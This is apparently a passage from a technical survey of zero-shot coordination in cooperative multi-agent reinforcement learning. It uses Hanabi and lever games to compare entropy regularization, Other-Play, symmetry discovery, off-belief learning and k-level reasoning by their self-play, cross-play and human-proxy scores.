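Learning agents have since overtaken most of the hand-written bots in self-play. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports best self-play scores above 24 for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with any number of players. The paper also finds that PPO's cross-play score depends mainly on the weight of the entropy bonus, an extra reward during training for spreading probability over several moves. After training, the agent always makes the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

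| Players | Low weight: self-play | Low weight: cross-play | High weight: self-play | High weight: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the low weight, the four-player agents are still nearly perfect with their copies but score 0.31 with each other. With the high weight, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores almost disappears. The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a method designed specifically for playing with strangers.

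Early in training, chance can determine which private convention a run adopts. A strong entropy bonus probably makes this rarer by pushing both players towards choosing every action with equal probability, so that a habit survives only if it raises the score early and clearly. Forkel and colleagues prove that in an idealized form of training, a strong enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, whatever its starting point. This policy treats interchangeable options, such as two colours, alike.

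They also trained agents that see only their latest observation, which needed a much higher weight to become compatible than agents with a memory. This counts against the idea that a short memory was enough to make the Rainbow agents agree, although the comparison is not exact because Rainbow learns differently.

The method can also miss the best compatible policy. Suppose two players each choose one of three options. Matching on the first or second scores 3, matching on the third scores 2, and a mismatch scores 0. Under a strong bonus, an agent gives equal probability to the first two options and less to the third. After training, it picks at random between the first two and averages 1.5, though always choosing the third would score 2. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, the gap closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could hardly play.

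Cross-play tests nearly always pair agents from a single program, whereas zero-shot coordination is about agents from teams that each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this matters for Other-Play, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. They trained 176 agents on the game Yokai with 22 variants of one program and kept the 11 variants that learned to play well. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different variants. The usual test was therefore a fair substitute in this case, but the study covered one method in one game, and a single team wrote all the variants.

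Language models may not show the same collapse. In a preliminary Hanabi test in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model scored between what each model scored when playing with copies of itself. To approximate human partners, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) pairs Hanabi agents with human proxies, which are models trained on human games.

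## How does Other-Play remove arbitrary conventions, and which ones remain?

Other-Play changes the self-play objective so that private conventions no longer help during training. Each player sees the game under its own random relabelling, such as a shuffle of the card colours, so a convention tied to one label works no better than chance. Hu and colleagues proposed the method together with the zero-shot coordination problem. It substantially raised cross-play scores in Hanabi. However, it does not remove conventions that treat all colours alike, and someone must list the game's symmetries beforehand.

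### Symmetries and the new objective

A symmetry φ is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, three things must hold for every state s, action a, next state s′, observation o and player i:

- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the relabelled game moves between states with the same probabilities.
- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s), so it pays the same rewards.
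- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i), so each player sees the corresponding things with the same probabilities.

The paper's example is a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the room top to bottom is a symmetry as long as the robot's "up" and "down" moves are also swapped. In Hanabi, any shuffle of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 symmetries, including the one that changes nothing. Shuffling the ranks is not a symmetry, because the 1s must be played first and the deck holds more 1s than any other rank.

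A symmetry φ also turns a policy π into another policy, φ(π), which does in the relabelled situation what π does in the original one. If π plays its leftmost card after a red hint, and φ swaps red and blue, then φ(π) plays its leftmost card after a blue hint. The two policies score the same when each is paired with a copy of itself, and the rules give no reason to prefer either.

The two training objectives are:

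Self-play: max over π of J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: max over π of E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂))

E_φ is the average over all the symmetries, each equally likely. In the driving game, "both left" scores 1 under the self-play objective but 1/2 under Other-Play, because half of the time φ moves the partner to the right-hand side.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because they have no way to tell the levers apart, they can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

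Suppose that one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play never settles on it, because a pair that trains together can agree on a lever worth 1. Two agents from separate runs then choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so they average about 0.11. The Other-Play objective also gives 1/9 to any policy that picks one of the nine better levers, because φ moves the partner's choice at random among them. No other lever has a reward of 0.9, so every symmetry leaves that lever in place, and a policy that chooses it scores 0.9.

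In 30 training runs with each method, self-play agents earned 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both. The odd lever is a kind of focal point because its payoff, which both players can read from the rules, makes it stand out even without a name.

Pulling the 0.9 lever is right only if the partner reasons the same way. With a partner trained by self-play, it earns nothing, while any other lever earns 1/9 on average. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would therefore choose at random among the levers with a reward of 1.

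### Why designers without shared labels should choose it

Hu and colleagues prove that the Other-Play score of π equals the score of two players who each, independently, draw a random symmetry before the game and play their part of π under it throughout. The proof takes two steps:

E_φ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) = E J(φ₁(π₁), φ₁φ₂(π₂)) = E J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))

The first equality holds because relabelling both players in the same way cannot change their score. If Ana and Ben both treat red as blue and blue as red, they do as well as before. The second equality holds because combining a fixed colour shuffle φ₁ with each of the 120 shuffles produces each of the 120 once. A random φ₂ followed by φ₁ is therefore also a random shuffle, independent of φ₁.

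Suppose two teams of designers agree on a learning rule but share no labels, so one team's colour 3 may be the other's colour 5. Hu and colleagues reason that the rule has no basis for choosing between π and its relabelled versions, so it must produce each equally often. The teams' agents then play together as if each had applied a random symmetry to π, and their average score is the Other-Play score of π. The rule that maximizes this score is therefore the best one both teams could adopt, and neither team would gain by switching rules while its partner uses Other-Play.

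The last part of the argument assumes that the objective has a single best policy, apart from relabelled versions of it. That assumption turned out to be false in general.

### Shuffled colours in Hanabi

Other-Play can be added to any self-play algorithm. At the start of each training game, the program shuffles the colour labels separately for each player and applies that shuffle to everything that player sees and does.

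Suppose Ana's shuffle shows her red cards as blue, and Ben's shows him red cards as white. To point out Ben's red card, Ana's network chooses the hint "blue". The program turns this into a real red hint, and Ben's network receives it as "white". Ben also sees the red stack as white, so the literal information gets through and he learns which stack his card belongs to. A code such as "the fifth colour means discard your first card" fails because, across shuffles, the fifth colour in Ana's network reaches Ben's network as each of the five colours equally often.

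Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD and to the version of SAD that also predicts whether each of its cards is playable. They trained twelve agents with each method. These are the average scores, with points kept when a pair runs out of lives:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
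| SAD with the added task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play barely lowered SAD's self-play score and multiplied its cross-play score by six. Used alone, it raised cross-play scores less than the prediction task, which makes no use of symmetries. Hu and colleagues think the task helps because it encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. Agents trained with both methods scored best in cross-play, 4.4 points above those trained with the prediction task alone, but this gap shrinks to 1.4 points when the worst agent is left out of each group. The best agent trained with both also scored higher with human players than a self-play agent did.

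### Conventions that survive the shuffle

Shuffling colours penalizes a policy only for treating one colour differently from another. A rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" stays the same under all 120 shuffles, so Other-Play does not penalize it, even though it is arbitrary. One of the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play learned this rule.

The agent with the best cross-play score in the same group instead used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card or to narrow down what a later rank hint would mean. The two agents played badly together, because when the first gave a colour hint to protect a card, the other would tend to play the card in its fifth position.

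Network size seemed to affect how many of these conventions appeared. The twelve agents had four designs, with one or two layers of artificial neurons before the memory and with or without a connection that bypassed the memory. Agents with the simplest design scored almost perfectly with each other. As the networks grew more complex, Hu and colleagues saw different strategies emerge and cross-play scores fall. A likely reason is that a small network can learn fewer of the conventions that Other-Play permits, so separate runs more often end up with the same one. With only three agents per design, the evidence for this pattern is weak.

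A group of agents can also agree on a convention that Other-Play did not select. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained new Other-Play agents that scored 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. These agents almost always pointed out a playable card by naming its rank. For example, if the red 1 and 2 were on the table and the partner drew the red 3, the agent said "3" and the partner played it.

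Hinting colour would also have worked, and it treats all colours alike. To show this, the researchers trained a second agent, Color Bot, with an extra reward for colour hints early in training. The Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 points when paired with Color Bot. Their cross-play score of 21.77 was high because their training runs shared a preference for rank hints, which did not come from the Other-Play objective.

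### Several best policies for one game

Treutlein and colleagues turned the informal idea of "designers who share no labels" into a precise problem. Their label-free coordination game has four steps:

1. Each designer receives a copy of the same game in which the states, actions, observations and players have random new names.
2. Each designer trains a joint policy on that copy with a learning algorithm of their choice.
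3. The policies are translated back into the original names, and a team forms by taking one player from each designer's joint policy.
4. Every designer receives the team's score.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm that scores highest when every designer uses it. If Hu and colleagues' argument held in general, Other-Play would always solve this problem.

The counterexample is the two-round lever game. There are two levers, a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Both players have to guess in the first round, which averages 0. After a mismatch they guess again, which also averages 0. After a match they can be sure of another if both repeat their choice or both switch, so either rule averages 1/2 over the whole game. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after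 a match, and their average is −1/2. If training ends in each rule half the time, agents from separate runs average 0.

Shuffling does not help here because a symmetry applies to the whole game. Swapping the two levers in both rounds leaves the rules "repeat" and "switch" unchanged, so each keeps its full Other-Play score. Players who match in the first round can then both identify "the lever we both pulled" and, because there are only two levers, "the other one".

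The problem disappears if there are more levers. With ten, players who have matched cannot agree on which of the other nine to switch to, so only repeating works. With three, players who match can repeat, and players who mismatch can both move to the one unused lever. They always match in the second round, and so average 4/3 matches per game.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play may have the same cause, and that better training would not close it. The conflicting uses of colour hints fit this explanation. Wolski and colleagues also found that cross-play scores in the game Yokai tend to form several clusters, as one would expect if training ends in one of a few incompatible conventions. Neither finding shows that the conflicting policies score equally well on the Other-Play objective, which they would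 have to do for the counterexample to apply.

### Breaking the tie

When Other-Play leaves several best policies, every designer can use the same rule to choose between them. Treutlein and colleagues call this method Other-Play with tie-breaking. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with the same tie-breaking function, and keeps the one with the highest score.

The function must not depend on labels, so the program first relabels the levers in each game by order of appearance. The first lever pulled becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. After a match, repeating the lever is therefore recorded as "0, 0" and switching as "0, 1", whichever levers the players used. A neural network with random weights, which all designers generate from the same random seed, then maps each relabeled game to a number. The policy's value is the average of these numbers over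 many games.

Each designer needs to train enough policies for the preferred one to be among them. If runs end in "repeat" or "switch" with equal probability, two designers agree half the time when they train one policy each and 99 percent of the time when they train eight each. Treutlein and colleagues trained up to 32 in their experiments and came close to the best possible cross-play score. They prove that the method solves the label-free coordination problem and that its score equals the highest possible Other-Play score.

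They then argue that this solution shows the problem is the wrong one, because a random network that all designers agree to use is an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out such agreements. In the two-lever game there is at least a natural preference for the simpler rule, "repeat", but other games have no such preference.

One example is a game of three rounds. In each of the first two, the team gains 1 point if both players pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and loses 1 point otherwise. In the last round, the first player earns the team a point by pulling lever 3, whatever the second player does. This round is unrelated to the earlier ones, but it makes the players distinguishable. The policies with the best Other-Play score use that difference to settle who switches levers after a first-round mismatch and who stays, which guarantees a match in the second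 round, but the choice of which player switches is arbitrary.

If both designers pick the same player to change its choice after a mismatch, and their agents repeat after a match, the team averages 2 points. If they pick different players, both agents change or both stay, and the average falls to 1. Two agents that guess again after a mismatch average 1.5 and need no agreement about roles. Treutlein and colleagues prefer guessing again, but no optimal learning algorithm for the label-free problem would learn it, because the problem rewards the extra half point from agreeing on roles.

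Other-Play uses too few symmetries in the two-lever game, but a method can also use too many. In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general method for choosing among equilibria that also ignores labels. In the two-round game with ten levers, their method lets the labels change separately in each round. Players who match on a lever in the first round therefore can't identify it in the second, and have to guess again.

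Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers should be allowed to share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not labels, random seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so their proposal has no straightforward formal definition. In the tests with different variants of one Other-Play program, agents did as well with partners from other variants as with partners from their own, which addresses one part of this proposal.

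### Finding the symmetries

Hu and colleagues gave their program the game's symmetries. Finding them is easy for Hanabi, because the rules make it clear that the colours are interchangeable, but it is hard in general. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding a game's symmetries is as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same except for the names of their points.

An incomplete list of symmetries can hurt Other-Play's performance. OvercookedV2 is a cooperative cooking game in which, in the layout tested, only one of the two players sees the recipe. An earlier study that shuffled the ingredients reported a cross-play score of 47 for Other-Play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports 116.8 after centring each agent's view on the agent itself. The original view placed the agent's surroundings on a fixed map, and training runs developed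 conventions tied to particular positions on it. The centred view made these conventions harder to learn. Even with this change, Other-Play's advantage over plain PPO, which scored 104.2, was within the margin of error.

Several groups have tried to write programs that discover symmetries. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which one agent must convey a meaning to another through messages that take energy to send, such as a robot's arm movements. Messages that took equal energy would be interchangeable, but when the energy differs, agents that have never met can assign the lowest-energy movement to the most common meaning. The paper's algorithm finds the remaining symmetries step by step and reaches the best policy for agents that have never met.

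Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, loosened the definition of a symmetry to include any relabelling of actions and observations that turns every policy that is optimal in self-play into another optimal one, even if it changes the rules of the game. Suppose that matching on one lever gives a point immediately and matching on another gives a point one step later. Swapping the levers changes when the reward arrives, so it is not a symmetry under Hu and colleagues' definition. But the two conventions are equally good and incompatible, and the looser definition treats them as equivalent. It therefore also discards the difference in timing, which two strangers might have used to agree on a lever.

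To learn these symmetries in Hanabi, each agent goes through the following steps:

1. It trains six policies by self-play. These policies sometimes try weaker moves, so that a relabelling has to make sense in unusual positions as well.
2. It picks a random swap of two moves and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the six policies, seen through this relabelling, still score well. It repeats this for 64 swaps.
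3. It keeps the eleven relabellings that best preserve the scores and uses them as the set of symmetries in Other-Play.

Five such agents averaged 23.74 in self-play and 21.64 in cross-play. Agents trained with PPO alone scored 4.02 in cross-play, and those also given all 120 colour shuffles scored 8.61. The learned relabellings probably helped more because they also cover differences between conventions that don't involve colour. However, the colour-shuffle baseline was weak, since Other-Play with the same shuffles had reached 15.32 and 21.77 in studies that built it on other learning algorithms.

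The learned symmetries helped much less in OvercookedV2. On a different kitchen layout, they raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but cut the self-play score from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two narrowed mainly because the agents became worse at the game. Muglich and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the policies it learns from, and that it fails on the two-lever game, where no relabelling they allow connects "repeat" and "switch".

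Training with a strong entropy bonus avoids the search for symmetries. Forkel and colleagues trained PPO agents this way without giving them any symmetries, and the agents did better in two-player cross-play than any of the Other-Play agents described here.

### Games with nothing left to agree on

Removing arbitrary conventions is enough for agents to coordinate only if the game offers some other basis for coordination, like the 0.9 lever. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduces a game that has no such basis. Two players look at five cards in different colours, spend seven steps pointing at cards, and then privately pick one each. They score 1 if they pick the same card. Neither player normally sees where the other points.

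PPO agents scored perfectly in self-play but about 0.2 in cross-play, which is chance level, because each pair had settled on its own choice of card. Under Other-Play, which shuffled colours and positions, the agents stayed at chance even with their own partners. A high entropy bonus did not improve cross-play at any strength tested.

The paper's solution, MATE, lets the agents agree during the game. Each agent's network computes an attention map, a set of weights that shows which parts of the image most influence its decision. MATE shows each agent its partner's latest map and rewards it for attending to the objects its partner will focus on next. The agents gradually converge on one card. They scored 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play. On the cooking game, MATE scored 132.2 and Other-Play scored 116.8.

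The method still needed Other-Play. Without the shuffles, the agents went back to perfect scores in self-play and chance-level scores in cross-play, because they could agree on a card without using their partner's attention. MATE's agents also receive information that the other agents lack, and a partner can provide it only if its designers expose its attention map in the same form. The researchers did not test the method with people, who would have to supply a similar signal through their gaze.

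## Can agents be trained to read an action only for its literal content?

Off-belief learning trains an agent to infer from its partner's past moves only what the rules guarantee, and to ignore why the partner made them. This rules out conventions that Other-Play allows, such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card", and does not require a list of the game's symmetries beforehand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained Hanabi agents this way in *Off-Belief Learning*. The agents scored 20.92 out of 25 with their own copies, 20.85 with agents from other runs, and 13.56 with a model of human play. Repeating the training adds inferences about the partner one step at a time and raises all three scores, but the score with the human model stays below 17.

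### One policy for the past, another for the future

A Hanabi player has to judge what the partner's earlier moves revealed and what the partner will do next. Self-play bases both judgments on the same policy, so once Ana and Ben have learned a convention, such as using "green" for playable cards, it sustains itself.

Off-belief learning uses a fixed policy, π₀, which usually picks legal moves at random, and a policy in training, π₁. At each turn, the agent looks for the move that would be best if all the players had followed π₀ until now and would follow π₁ from then on.

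Let τⁱ be everything that player i has seen and done so far, and let τ be a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. Many complete histories usually fit what the player has seen. The belief B(τ | τⁱ) is the probability of each one, assuming that the players followed π₀. The value of the player's situation is then:

V(τⁱ) = Σ over τ of B(τ | τⁱ) · V₁(τ)

Here V₁(τ) is the average score still to come if everyone plays π₁ from τ onwards, and Q(a | τⁱ) is the value of taking action a now and following π₁ afterwards. The policy π₁ picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the policy favours the best action. When T is close to zero, it almost always picks that one.

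Suppose again that Ana says "green" about Ben's leftmost card. A random player would give this hint equally often whether or not the card fits, so Ben still puts the chance that it fits at 2 in 9, and he waits. Ana can deliberately help him by saying "2" about the same card on her next turn, because Ben then knows exactly what he holds and plays it. Hu and colleagues call this grounded signalling, and an agent can learn it because it expects its partner to play competently later.

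### The cat-and-dog game

Hu and colleagues first tested the method on a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability, and Bob does not. She can do one of three things:

- Leave, which ends the game and earns the pair 1 point.
- Set a light to on or off, which is free. Bob then sees only the light.
- Remove a barrier, which costs 5 points. Bob then sees the pet.

If Alice has not left, Bob can leave for 0.5 points or guess the pet. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

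In self-play, the pair can agree that "on" means cat or that "on" means dog, and it scores the full 10 either way. Ten separately trained agents split between the two codes. When Hu and colleagues paired these agents with each other, about half the pairs scored +10 and the others −10.

Under off-belief learning, Bob interprets the light as if Alice had acted at random. A random Alice would switch it on equally often for a cat and a dog, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn him 0 on average, so he leaves for 0.5. If he can see the pet, he guesses correctly for 10. Alice gets 0.5 by using the light, 1 by leaving and 10 − 5 = 5 by removing the barrier, so she removes it. All ten runs earned 5, both with their own copies and with each other.

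Whether 5 is a good result depends on the partner. If Alice and Bob share a code for the light with probability p, and Bob guesses, their expected score from using the light is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This exceeds 5 only when p is above 3/4. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either code have p = 1/2, so they should remove the barrier instead. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models often choose a code anyway and score below 5 with each other.

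### Why separate runs agree

For a given π₀ and T, off-belief learning has exactly one solution. Hu and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the game, as in the example. At the last decision, the value of each action depends only on the rules and on beliefs fixed by π₀. The formula turns these values into probabilities and gives equally good actions the same probability, so ties are not broken by chance. The last decision therefore has only one solution, which in turn determines the solution for the decision before it, and so on back to the start.

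In self-play, the right belief at the last decision depends on how the players moved earlier, and those moves depend on what they will do at the last decision, so several solutions are possible. If designers using off-belief learning agree on π₀ and T, their agents should do as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

A random π₀ also makes π₁ the best possible grounded policy as T approaches zero. Bayes' rule weights each hand a player might hold by how likely the deck was to produce it, whether it fits what the player has seen, and how likely π₀ was to make the partner's moves. A random π₀ ignores hidden cards, so it makes those moves with the same probability for every possible hand. The last factor therefore cancels, leaving only grounded information. Any other π₀ that uses only information shared by all players gives the same result.

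The new policy is also at least as good as π₀, except for a small loss due to the temperature. Suppose the players use π₁ only for the last move. Their beliefs are correct because they followed π₀ until then, so choosing the move that looks best cannot lower the average score. The same reasoning lets them switch to π₁ for the move before that, and so on back to the first move.

Hu and colleagues put the loss from the temperature T at no more than T/e per move, or about 0.37T. That limit is too low for a player with three or more options. If one option is worth 0 and two others are worth −1.5T, a player following the formula loses about 0.46T on average. The loss never exceeds T times the natural logarithm of the number of options. It still disappears as T approaches zero, so the correction does not change the conclusion.

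### Training with imagined hands

A program can compute every belief in the cat-and-dog game, but Hanabi has far too many histories. Letting agents play π₀ for a while and then switch to π₁ would be correct but wasteful, because random players rarely reach the positions that competent players face. Hu and colleagues instead trained a neural network, called a belief model, on games between random players. It learns to predict a player's own hand, card by card, from what that player has seen. The training of π₁ then repeats these steps:

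1. Two copies of π₁ play a real game, and the player whose turn it is chooses an action.
2. The program draws a hand from the belief model and puts it in place of that player's real hand. The result is a fictitious state that looks the same to the player.
3. The program applies the action to the fictitious state, and the partner replies using π₁.
4. The points from both moves, plus the estimated value of the player's next turn, become the target for the network's estimate of that action.
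5. The real game continues with the real hand.

Suppose the two copies begin to hint "green" only for playable cards. In the real games, Ben's green card then always fits. But the program scores his move on imagined hands, in which the green card fits only 2 times in 9, so playing it loses a life more often than it gains a point. Because the private code never raises the score, training gives the agents no incentive to develop it.

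For this to work, the scoring has to use the imagined hands. If an ordinary self-play agent were only given the grounded probabilities as an extra input, the real green cards would still be playable, and the network would learn to play them whatever that input showed. Scoring imagined hands requires a simulator that can start from any state the program chooses, which other training methods do not need.

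### Adding inferences one level at a time

When a partner uses a scarce hint on one card, a person suspects there is a reason. To train agents to make such inferences, Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure. They replace π₀ with the grounded policy, called level 1, to train level 2, and then use level 2 in the same way to train level 3.

Level 1 agents tend to give helpful hints, so a level 1 Ana is more likely to say "green" when the card will soon be useful. A level 2 Ben who assumes his partner plays this way puts the chance that his card fits above 2 in 9. He can also learn from moves his partner avoids, because a player who passes up a good-looking move has probably seen a reason not to make it. The strength of these inferences comes from the level 1 policy, not from chance events during training.

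The resulting conventions are less arbitrary than those of self-play. In Hanabi, a level 1 agent names a card's colour before its rank when the colour is more likely to let its partner play a card, and otherwise names the rank first. The belief model for level 2 learns this order, so which one an agent names first also conveys information. If another round of training leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is an equilibrium, apart from the loss due to the temperature, because the players' beliefs then match how their partners play.

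The Rational Speech Acts framework, which describes much of how people communicate, has a similar structure. It starts with a listener who takes words literally and then adds speakers and listeners who reason about each other.

### K-level reasoning and cognitive hierarchies

Behavioural economists had already proposed levels of reasoning to explain why people depart from equilibrium play. In k-level reasoning, level 0 moves at random, and each higher level plays the best response to the level just below it. In a cognitive hierarchy, each level plays the best response to a mixture of all the lower levels. Experiments suggest that people usually reason only a few steps deep.

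In both schemes, a level 1 player expects its partner to keep moving at random. In the cat-and-dog game, a Bob who sees the pet but acts at random averages only about 0.17 points, because he is as likely to guess wrong as right. Removing the barrier would then lose almost 5 points, so Alice leaves for 1 point instead. Hu and colleagues found that cognitive-hierarchy agents left at level 1 and never learned to remove the barrier. At later levels they went straight to signalling with the light, with the same +10 and −10 scores as self-play.

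In k-level training, the cause is probably that a level 2 Bob trains only with a level 1 Alice, who leaves at once. He never gets a turn, so training does not determine how he responds to the light. His response therefore differs between runs, and an Alice who trains with him later can exploit whatever it happens to be.

The difference is also large in turn-based games without hidden information. Past moves in these games reveal nothing beyond the visible position, so off-belief learning finds the best policy at level 1. A cognitive hierarchy can need as many levels as the game has moves, because each level corrects play only one step further from the end.

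### Scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained four levels, each with five random seeds, and tested them with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that uses rank hints to point out playable cards, while Color Bot uses colour hints to do so. Clone Bot is a human proxy trained by behavioural cloning on 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. It averages 21.01 when paired with a copy of itself.

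| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
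| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

SAD's self-play and cross-play scores come from the Other-Play study and use partial scoring, while the other scores use strict scoring. Other-Play does well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents.

Level 1 agents use almost no conventions and score about 21 in Hanabi. The best self-play agents score about 24.5, so conventions are worth roughly 3.5 points to a pair that shares them. Level 1 agents know both the colour and the rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they play. For another 28 percent they know only the rank, usually when any card of that rank would be safe. Late in the game they sometimes play a card they know nothing about, but they stop doing so once they are down to their last life.

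The scores with Clone Bot are evidence against using cross-play to predict how well an agent will do with people. Level 1 agents lose almost nothing with a partner from another run, but their score drops from 20.85 to 13.56 with Clone Bot. Level 1 agents share a grounded way of playing that the people whose games Clone Bot copies do not use. Clone Bot's hints carry extra meanings that level 1 agents ignore, and it probably reads such meanings into their hints.

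Other-Play beats level 1 by about a point in cross-play, 21.77 to 20.85, but scores five points less with Clone Bot. Level 4 beats Other-Play by 2 points in cross-play and by more than 8 with Clone Bot. From level 2 to level 4, scores rise with Color Bot and fall with Rank Bot, so the higher levels are moving towards particular conventions that help with some partners and hurt with others.

Results with three players are similar. Level 4 scores 23.02 in cross-play, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. With Clone Bot, however, it scores only 13.88, slightly less than level 2's 14.09. Clone Bot itself averages 17.46.

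Part of the shortfall comes from Clone Bot, not the agents. An agent trained only by imitation plays badly in positions that were missing from the human games. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues examined 6,144 games in which a level 4 agent and Clone Bot lost their last life. The level 4 agent was responsible for 663 of the losses, or 11 percent, and Clone Bot for the rest. Clone Bot may have misread the agent's hints or met positions unlike those it had learned from, and the counts can't distinguish between these.

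*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tries to make such partners more robust by training its cloned models further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves people made. *The Convention Gap* more directly measures the difference between agents' conventions and people's.

### Training all the k-levels at once

The Other-Play study had tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi without success. In their k-level paper, Cui and colleagues got much better results by changing the training schedule. The usual approach trains one level for 24 hours, freezes it, then trains the next level to play with it. The synchronous version trains all five levels together for 24 hours, regularly giving each level an updated copy of the one below.

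Cui and colleagues also trained a further agent as the best response to all the levels, with most of the weight on the top two. These are the scores at level 5 and for the further agent:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels together | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.59 |
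| Best response to all k-levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

An agent that trains with a frozen partner learns that partner's quirks. In the one-at-a-time version, a level 5 agent scored 22.77 with the level 4 agent it had trained with and 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. It lost its last life in 0.4 percent of games with the familiar partner and about 20 percent with the unfamiliar ones. In the synchronous version, it scored 23.47 with the familiar partner and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones, and both loss rates were below 1 percent.

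A partner that changes during training is harder to overfit because it starts out nearly random and only gradually becomes predictable. Over the whole run, its moves therefore reveal less about its cards than the finished agent's would. Cui and colleagues checked this by training one belief model on many stages of a level 1 agent and another on only the final stage. The first predicted hidden cards less accurately, with an error of 1.70 compared with 1.58. Synchronous training therefore pushes agents towards grounded information without using imagined hands, but it doesn't guarantee that separate runs will agree.

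The best response to all k-levels does about as well with Clone Bot as level 4 of off-belief learning. It scored 16.59, while level 4 scored 16.00 in Cui and colleagues' tests, 16.76 in Hu and colleagues' and 16.19 in *Off-Team Learning*. Cui's and Hu's groups trained their versions of Clone Bot on different numbers of games.

### Simultaneous moves and conventions formed during play

The proof that off-belief learning has one solution assumes that players take turns. In the driving game, both drivers choose simultaneously and there is no past to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play and can end at "both left" or "both right". Hu and colleagues suggest giving the moves an artificial order, in which the second player doesn't see the first player's move and assumes that the first player followed π₀. Designers would have to agree on the order as well, because a different order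 can lead to a different policy.

This makes the solution unique but not necessarily good. In the game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, a second player who assumes the first pulled a lever at random expects 0.1 from each of the nine and 0.09 from the other. The second player therefore picks among the nine at random, and the first can do no better than to do the same. They match one time in nine and average 0.11, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play. More levels do not help, because level 2 assumes a partner who picks among the nine.

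Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief agents also ignore any convention formed during play. In the two-lever game with two rounds, for example, players who match in the first round could repeat their choices in the second, but an off-belief agent treats the match as the product of two random choices and guesses again. Hu and colleagues list using such conventions among the human abilities that their method lacks, along with discarding cards in ways that a partner can easily predict.

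### Errors that grow with each level

In theory every level has a single solution, but in the cat-and-dog game the runs diverged at the higher levels. Some positions come up so rarely that training estimates their values poorly, and the next level builds on the errors. A higher temperature might reduce this.

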